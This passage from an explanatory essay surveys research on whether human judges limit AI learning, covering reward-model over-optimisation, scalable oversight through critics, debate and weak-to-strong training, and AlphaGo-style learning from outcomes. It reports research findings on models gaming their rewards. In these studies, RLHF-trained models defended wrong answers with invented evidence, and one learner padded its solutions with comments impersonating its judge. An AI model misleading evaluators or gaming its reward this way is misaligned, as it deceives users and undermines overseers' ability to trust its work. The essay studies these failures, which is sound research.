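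The rates for wrong steps are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% in the third row could be as low as 2.1% if only mistakes that both annotators noticed count, or as high as 22.8% if one annotator is enough. The annotators could look at a correct solution while they marked, and primary-school problems are easy for adults to check, so human judgement is unlikely to limit performance on this task. The models date from 2022, but the comparison between the two kinds of feedback is still informative.

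### How far can a learner push a reward model?

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when training goes too far. They trained a series of policies on an early version of their reward model, allowing each one to drift further from the starting policy than the last, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with the posters' own. The summaries improved with a little training, but as training continued people liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

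Over-optimisation occurs when a learner keeps raising its measured reward after the true reward has begun to fall. Studying it in detail would require an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimised a policy against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

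They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by ordinary reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. For both methods, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the new policy had moved from the starting policy. KL is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and for best-of-n it is about log n − 1 when n is large.

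Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of KL and found that these formulas fit the true reward R, measured from the starting policy's level:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model, including its size and the amount of data it learned from. In both formulas, α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first and β how strongly the errors eventually pull it down. For best-of-n, the top of the curve is where the slope, α − 2βd, equals zero. That happens at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

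| Distance d | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from six. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held up.

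Gao and colleagues consider two kinds of error as possible reasons why the true reward falls instead of levelling off. Suppose first that the small reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise. The answer with the highest score will then tend to be good, but noise will also tend to have raised its score. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average. Progress is then slower than the scores suggest, but under these assumptions more optimisation still increases the true reward, so this kind of error can't explain the fall.

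The second kind of error appears when the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would give high scores to long answers in general. A policy strongly optimised against it would then write answers far longer than any in the data, past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error causes most of the fall. This fits with β shrinking as the reward model grew, since a larger reward model should score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

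Gao and colleagues also compared policies of two sizes. Both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, with nearly the same gap between measured and true reward, so the larger policy did not seem to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started from a higher level and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that a system able to manipulate its reward model deliberately might not follow their formulas at all.

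Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimisation also occurs with this approach, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the results well. Those experiments used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward.

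### Do more comparisons help?

If the reward model is the weak point, developers can train it on more data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the share of human choices their reward model predicted correctly by about 1.1 percentage points. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved with more, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect.

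Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a scaling law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach. This peak rose roughly in line with the square root of log M.

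They derive the pattern from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a policy can move at most a KL of K from its starting point, its gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. The reason for the second limit is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The best that training can do is to find the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. The formula also suggests how far to let a policy drift. K should grow with log M, because a policy that stays closer wastes some of the data and one that goes further risks over-optimisation.

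Further improvement on this curve soon requires many more comparisons. I calculate from the formula that repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion.

A curve that follows log M itself fits the smallest model's results almost as well, and it would put the figure nearer 150 million. Neither curve levels off completely, so there is no fixed limit in this setting, but each further gain requires a larger increase in M. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues randomly changed about a third of the labels. They used no human labels, and selected or reweighted a fixed policy's answers instead of training a new one.

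Other work on RLHF as a whole points to similarly modest returns. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied model size, the data and the amount of computing, and concluded that RLHF uses extra computing less efficiently than the initial training on text. Larger reward models helped a little. Sampling more answers to each request helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. Larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model, as Gao and colleagues had also found.

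A stronger policy starts with better answers, so it has less left to gain, even from a perfect judge. The size of the gain in that last result therefore doesn't show whether stronger policies are running into the limits of their judge.

More data can even reduce performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method for selecting which requests to train on. When the researchers raised the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50%, performance fell noticeably. Their explanation is that good training requests are scarce, so a larger selection includes worse ones. This problem comes from the training requests and would arise even if the judge were perfect.

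### When people approve of wrong answers

A confident tone can't impress a gold model the way it can impress a person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested real people on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and about 34 tests determined whether the program was correct.

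Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF on each task. They hired 35 people to evaluate the answers about passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to evaluate the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more when they were right, and they did not know which model had produced the work. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected on the website Chatbot Arena.

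| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Evaluators' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators also became less accurate, and in the first row they were less accurate than chance. Among questions that both versions of the model got wrong, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. For programs, the share rose by about 18 percentage points.

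The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. As with the software agent that hides error messages, the training rewarded work that looked good, which was apparently easier to learn to produce than correct work.

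The programming result needs a more careful reading, because no human opinion went into the reward. There were too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues observed how people check programs and found that they typically wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the official set. This reward imitated the evaluators' habits and matched their verdicts almost as well as they matched one another's. But it was also an automatic check of what the program did when it ran, so a developer who trained on too few tests could get the same result without thinking about human judgement at all.

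The models were also small (about 7 billion parameters) and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. A more capable model might be better both at giving correct answers and at arguing for wrong ones.

### The judge's error and the copy's error

In most of these experiments, the learner trains on a reward model, which is an imperfect copy of the judge. If r is the reward model's score for an answer, and J and V are again the judge's score and the true value, then

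r − V = (r − J) + (J − V)

The first bracket is the reward model's error in copying the judge, and the second is the judge's own error. One way to tell them apart is to show the judge an answer that the reward model scored highly. If the judge dislikes it, the error is in the reward model. If the judge likes it too, but a better check shows that it is wrong, the error is the judge's.

By this test, the over-optimised summaries resulted from errors in the reward model, since people disliked them as soon as they saw them. Stiennon and colleagues found that the reward model was more biased towards long summaries than people were. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

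The peak in Gao and colleagues' curves also comes entirely from the copy's error because, as they point out, they defined the gold model's scores as the truth, so the judge could not be wrong. The same is true of the slow gains that Aouad and colleagues measured. Christiano and colleagues saw an extreme case in the game Pong when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The comparisons came from the program that never makes a mistake, so the judge can't have caused this.

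Errors of this kind shrink when developers collect more comparisons, use a larger reward model or stop training earlier. Fresh comparisons also help because they cover answers the policy has recently started to give. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final true reward if α and β stay the same across rounds.

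Outcome-based training can also suffer from errors in a learned reward model. Suppose the developers of the health assistant didn't want to wait six weeks for each result, and trained a network to predict the change in a user's heart rate from the text of a plan. A policy optimised hard enough against this prediction would produce plans whose predicted benefit is too high, even though the network was trained only on real measurements. Over-optimisation of a reward model is therefore not evidence that human judgement in particular caps performance.

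The judge's own errors are different, because even a perfect copy of the judge would preserve them. The clearest example is the passage experiments of Wen and colleagues, in which real people accepted wrong answers. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project whose raters liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their own raters more thoroughly and checked their work throughout, reaching 77% agreement between raters and researchers.

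Even the passage experiments support only part of Silver and Sutton's argument, which is about good strategies that a rater scores too low. Wen and colleagues mainly found bad answers that people scored too high. Underrated answers are harder to study because a learner soon stops giving them, so evaluators rarely see them. To find out what the learner had given up, researchers could train a second system on correct answers and measure how much of its best work the same evaluators reject.

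## Can the judge be improved enough to raise the ceiling?

Silver and Sutton's argument assumes that the judge stays the same while the learner improves. Researchers in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, question that assumption. They want AI to help the judge, and that help to improve as the AI does, so that the ceiling on its performance rises too.

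### A judge who gets help from the learner

One proposal of this kind is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) introduced in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The method is meant for tasks such as designing a transit system, which no single person understands well enough to judge and whose results take years to appear.

A person splits a hard question into smaller ones and gives these to copies of the AI. If the question is whether an exercise plan suits a 60-year-old with a bad knee, the person might ask one copy which exercises load the knee, another how quickly the weights increase, and a third how much rest the plan allows. The person combines the replies into an answer, and the AI learns to give that answer without splitting the question. A person working with several copies of the improved AI can then answer harder questions, and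 the AI trains on those answers too.

At first the AI answers at random, so the team does no better than the person alone, and the AI learns only what the person can answer unaided. Suppose the person always asks five smaller questions and the AI copies each team perfectly. After the first round, each copy of the AI is equivalent to one person, so the second team is equivalent to six people, the third to 31 and the fourth to 156. To save the person's time, another network learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, and generates the AI's training data.

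In this version, the AI imitates the team's answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei suspect that in many important applications the team would instead act as a judge and supply the reward.

They tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, using tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question instead of tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

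Splitting a question helps most when the question is too big for one person. It helps less with a mistaken belief the person would never think to question. If someone believes strength training is bad for beginners, and the AI has learned this from them, a team equivalent to 156 such people will still give the strength plan a low score.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's October 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes the Go program AlphaGo Zero as a working example of a similar loop. The program has a network that suggests moves and a search that uses those suggestions to look ahead, taking 1,600 steps before each move. The search, which corresponds to the person with helpers, chooses better moves than the network would alone. The network then learns to predict the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger.

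The comparison fails in one important respect, because iterated amplification has no real results to correct it. AlphaGo Zero also learns to predict who will win, and the result of each game corrects its predictions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei write that in iterated amplification no external objective guides the learning, and that what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the replies.

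A reader made this point when Christiano republished the essay in 2019, commenting that someone eventually wins the game, which keeps the network grounded in reality. Christiano replied that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. AlphaGo Zero shows that a learner can improve by imitating a stronger version of itself, but it had game results to confirm that this version was stronger.

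### Adding a critic

A simpler form of help is an AI critic, which looks for mistakes in the learner's answer before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model with and without a critic. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI in place of the human judge.

The learner, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, trained on competition-style mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct, and its verdicts determined the reward. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In another, the learner's network also acted as a critic and, in that role, received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. A third version replaced the judge with an answer key.

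| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

This is close to the experiment missing from Silver and Sutton's chapter, since the starting model and the problems stayed the same while the source of the reward changed. The judge was an AI, however, and the version with a critic also used different training settings. The results come in the order that the ceiling argument predicts. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key:

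(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

The gap is less than five percentage points, though, and the judge itself solved only 66.7% of the problems. Even the learner trained on the judge's unaided opinion became better at the task than the judge.

The critic made a bigger difference later in training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the learner had found ways to influence the verdict. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

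The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its objections grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which left less room to explain subtle errors. They also report that the learner's accuracy improved in a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), but that the critic in that study misled the judge with false objections.

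In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward a critic when it led the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it gave the verdict itself. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy, and even a critic that can identify correct solutions is of limited use if the judge doesn't recognise a good objection.

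*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when critics help a judge, using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The weaker model in each pair was the judge. A critic improved the verdicts in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Almost all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

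In the three successful pairs, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, but they rejected right answers about as often as before. Silver and Sutton's argument depends on this second error. Kenton and colleagues' critic could not have helped much with that error either, since the critic was rewarded for arguing against every solution. Getting judges to recognise underrated exercise plans may require an AI that argues for them.

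Critics can help both people and AI judges. Elasky and colleagues cite *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) as evidence that critiques help people find flaws in AI-written code, although critics also invent problems. A programmer who acts on an invented problem may break working code, so *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) measures whether the final program is more correct than the original draft, rather than whether the reviewer's comments sound plausible.

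### Debates in front of a judge

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. They hoped that a true answer would be easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is looking for flaws.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates for human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar topic, such as mirror life or the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, the share did not change significantly (51.3% before,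 48.8% after).

Debate helped where one-sided advice did not. But guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a reward based on these judgements would still be very unreliable. Combining several people's choices in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

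A debate can also reward good rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used a trick such as technical-sounding language, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an average trick may be less effective. The two sides also never both used tricks in the same debate. In training, both debaters could learn them, and some of the effect might cancel out.

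Earlier studies suggest that debate helps most when the judge lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and the debates made judges more accurate. If a single adviser presents no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it, but an opposing debater has a reason to quote any that exists. Human judges still made mistakes, mostly because the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations.

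Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found less consistent results when the judge already had all the information (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). They examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest AI judge chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not take this into account.

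### Learners that correct their teachers

A poor judge may matter less if the learner can work out what the judge should have said. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

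performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible student − teacher)

The best possible student is the larger model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 70%, the student 75% and the best possible student 80%, the student has recovered (75 − 70) / (80 − 70), or half of the gap. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied all the teacher's flaws would recover none of the gap. Google DeepMind's mathematics results fit on the same scale if the judge's own score of 66.7% replaces the teacher's. The learner then recovered 0.56 of the gap with the judge alone and 0.76 with a critic.

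The highest result so far comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A student model with four billion parameters learned from a teacher with half a billion to predict which of two chat answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked as automated researchers for five days and found a method that recovered 0.97.

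The student in that method never trained on the correct labels, but the AI researchers could submit its predictions as often as they liked and see a score based on those labels each time. They were therefore using outcomes to choose among training methods that did not use the labels. A developer with only a weak judge could not have searched for a method this way.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the method also worked less well elsewhere, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, small enough to be noise. They suspect this was partly because they had tried only a simple way of drawing out what the model knew.

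In the original study, Burns and colleagues used a teacher at the level of GPT-2 to train GPT-4 on language tasks. Training GPT-4 only on the teacher's labels left it far below its full ability, which they took as a sign that methods like RLHF may work poorly for superhuman models without further work. Adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5.

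A student can beat its teacher here because it already has knowledge that the teacher lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that scores 60% could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that scores 70%, and attributes the gain to the two models' different knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which the teacher's labels draw out knowledge that the student already has.

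This counts against the idea that a judge's knowledge limits the learner's, but GPT-4 had already learned much of what it knew from human writing before the small model labelled anything. An exercise plan better than any people have written about would have to come from a source other than human writing.

### What happens as the gap grows?

Better help would not be enough if learners improved faster than their overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games between an AI overseer and an AI that tries to defeat it. They rated the models on the Elo scale, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for every one lost. From the results they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability:

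| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who picks at random would score 50% in that game. Success fell further in all four games as the gap grew.

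These estimates already allow the overseer to work in stages, much as in iterated amplification. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of five stages works 90% of the time, all five will work only 59% of the time.

In the debate game, greater ability helped judges but gave debaters almost no benefit. In the backdoor game, it helped the attacker more than the overseer. So the choice of oversight method may matter as much as the size of the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees.

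The percentages are rough because they come from extending fitted lines and from models playing roles that the researchers assigned. The games also test whether an overseer can stop an opponent, but an overseer could misjudge an unfamiliar exercise plan even when the assistant proposing it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Questions without known answers

In most of these tests, the experimenters needed to know the answers already so that they could measure whether the judge had improved. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason. But this limited the tests to questions that somebody had already settled. In the study of human judges, experts knew which statement about mirror life was true, and the debate only had to convey that knowledge to a non-expert. None of the tests with human judges included a strategy that every expert underrated.

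For the exercise plan, a critic could point out that the expert had overlooked the rest days, and a debater could cite research on strength training. Neither would show how this user's resting heart rate will change over six weeks. An AI trained on data from thousands of earlier users might predict the change well, but then the improved judge would depend on measured outcomes.

Board games show that even the best human judges can improve after being wrong. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared, and moves that nobody had played before became more common and more closely associated with good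 decisions. Some of the improvement could come from players memorising moves the programs often play, which another program would rate highly.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them directly to four top grandmasters. They showed the grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, along with the program's moves. The sample was small, but the grandmasters became better at solving positions of the same kind, even though they were already among the strongest players in the world.

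A Go professional who has studied these programs would probably judge an unusual move better than the experts who took Move 37 for a mistake. Professionals could learn this from the programs because the programs had trained on who won. No program has had comparable training on the results of exercise plans, so a trainer who wants to judge plans better has to rely on studies that followed people for months and measured what happened to them.

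## What has learning from outcomes achieved beyond human judgement?

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in Seoul. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line. Players normally make shoulder hits closer to the edge, because conventional teaching holds that one on the fifth line gives the opponent too much territory underneath.

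When AlphaGo played move 37, Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating live, put the stone on his display board and then moved it because he assumed that someone had entered the move wrongly, according to the forum post *what was so great about move 37*. Commentators first called the move a misclick, then said they didn't understand it, and then called it a known bad move. Redmond later wrote on the American Go Association's site that the move "really took me by surprise". Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

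Google used AlphaGo's own calculations to put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. A program that reproduced human play perfectly would therefore almost never have played it. But the figure only measures how rare a move is, and raters can like a rare move. Google gave the same odds for Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match.

In a Barbican Centre exhibit, Fan Hui, a professional Go player who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, says the move "goes against all conventional teaching". A rater would probably have marked it down for that reason.

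Winning one game doesn't prove that a particular move was good, since AlphaGo might have won without it. But AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would have played the same move after one other exchange of moves.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo first learned by copying human games, then improved by playing against itself. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the first stage. It was given the rules of Go and began by playing random moves.

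Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. At first, both are meaningless. Training repeats the three-step loop that Christiano compared to iterated amplification.

1. Before each move, the program looks ahead. Each of its 1,600 searches follows moves that the network considers likely or that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the winner, and the program uses this estimate to update its opinion of every move on the path. The share of searches that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favours stronger moves than p does.
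2. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training changes the network to reduce

   (z − v)² − Σ π log p

   where the sum runs over the possible moves. A further small term keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large.

The first part of the formula penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network gave a position 0.6, the penalty is 2.56 if the player went on to lose and 0.16 if the player won. The second part moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search.

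A version replaced its predecessor as the source of new games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games, and no person scored moves at any stage.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

### Predicting experts and beating them

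For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games from an online Go server. They then tested both networks on professional games.

| | Network trained on human games | AlphaGo Zero after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner of professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

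A network trained on human Go games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Ranking the two by their agreement with experts would therefore have put the weaker player first.

The second row is less reliable. The manuscript also contains the opposite claim, that the human-trained network predicted winners better. Silver and colleagues also gave predicting winners very little weight when they trained that network, which could explain some of its larger error.

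The human games came from amateurs, so part of the difference in playing strength could reflect the quality of the examples. Another program, AlphaGo Master, allows a better comparison. It also started from human games and used some human-designed features, but it then learned from the results of its own games with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human examples did not hold it to a human level once it learned from results. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

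Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. Silver and Sutton later used the same word about raters, but the 2017 experiment tested only the claim about copying, since it included no network trained on professionals' scores for each move. The evidence about raters in Go is therefore indirect. It consists of the reaction to Move 37 and AlphaGo Zero's use of established corner sequences (joseki). The program rediscovered several that professionals use, then came to favour variations that nobody had known. About 47 hours into training, for instance, it favoured a sequence common in professional play, which it later abandoned for a new variation. A rater who judged corner play by professional standards would have had little reason to push the program beyond the professional sequence.

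AlphaGo Zero's strength also depended heavily on searching during the game. After 40 days of training, it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated only 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in 2015. The search works because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move, so the program can look ahead without error.

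AlphaZero extended the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presents it as one generic algorithm for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Hassabis writes that it mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, then among the best specialised chess programs. AlphaZero found new strategies even though people had analysed chess with the help of such programs for years.

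### Proofs that a computer can check

AlphaProof applies the approach to mathematics. It writes proofs in a language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The reward depends on whether the kernel accepts the proof.

People still supplied most of the questions. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean, and the general training set grew to 80 million formal problems. A faulty translation does limited harm in training because it still gives AlphaProof a precise statement to try to prove. For an especially hard problem, the system generates many variants and trains only on those and the original, as a student might practise on easier versions.

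Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. This matched a silver medallist's score, above most contestants but below the best. But Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) notes that the system took several days of computation, whereas contestants have nine hours. The developers also acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia (2025).

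Later systems have gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports these results for programs that write proofs in Lean:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Aristotle | Gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 of 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a contest for university students |
| AxiomProver | All 12 Putnam problems |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | All 12 Putnam problems |

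Aristotle and AxiomProver have also produced Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A program can write a solution in Lean without having found it, so these results don't show how much of the discovery was the program's. Some larger projects still needed steady human help. Two experts worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to formalise a theorem, and one mathematician spent ten days guiding an AI through a result in mathematical physics.

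Mathematicians can recognise an unfamiliar proof that works, so these results don't prove that a human judge would have held the systems back. But mathematicians can't check enough proofs. At ten minutes each, reading AlphaProof's hundred million generated proofs would take one person more than 8,000 working years. The kernel's advantages over a competent mathematician are mostly speed and cost, though it also avoids the mistakes people make when they are tired or careless.

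### Programs scored by running them

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for better computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, code that runs a program and scores it. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator scores the new programs, and the best correct ones go into a database that the model draws on to propose further changes. The system also keeps some variety in the database so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

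The improvement from this loop accumulates in the collection of programs, so the language model does not have to change. A model trained mainly on human text can help find something that is not in that text.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers with four rows and four columns. It takes 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, while the usual method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

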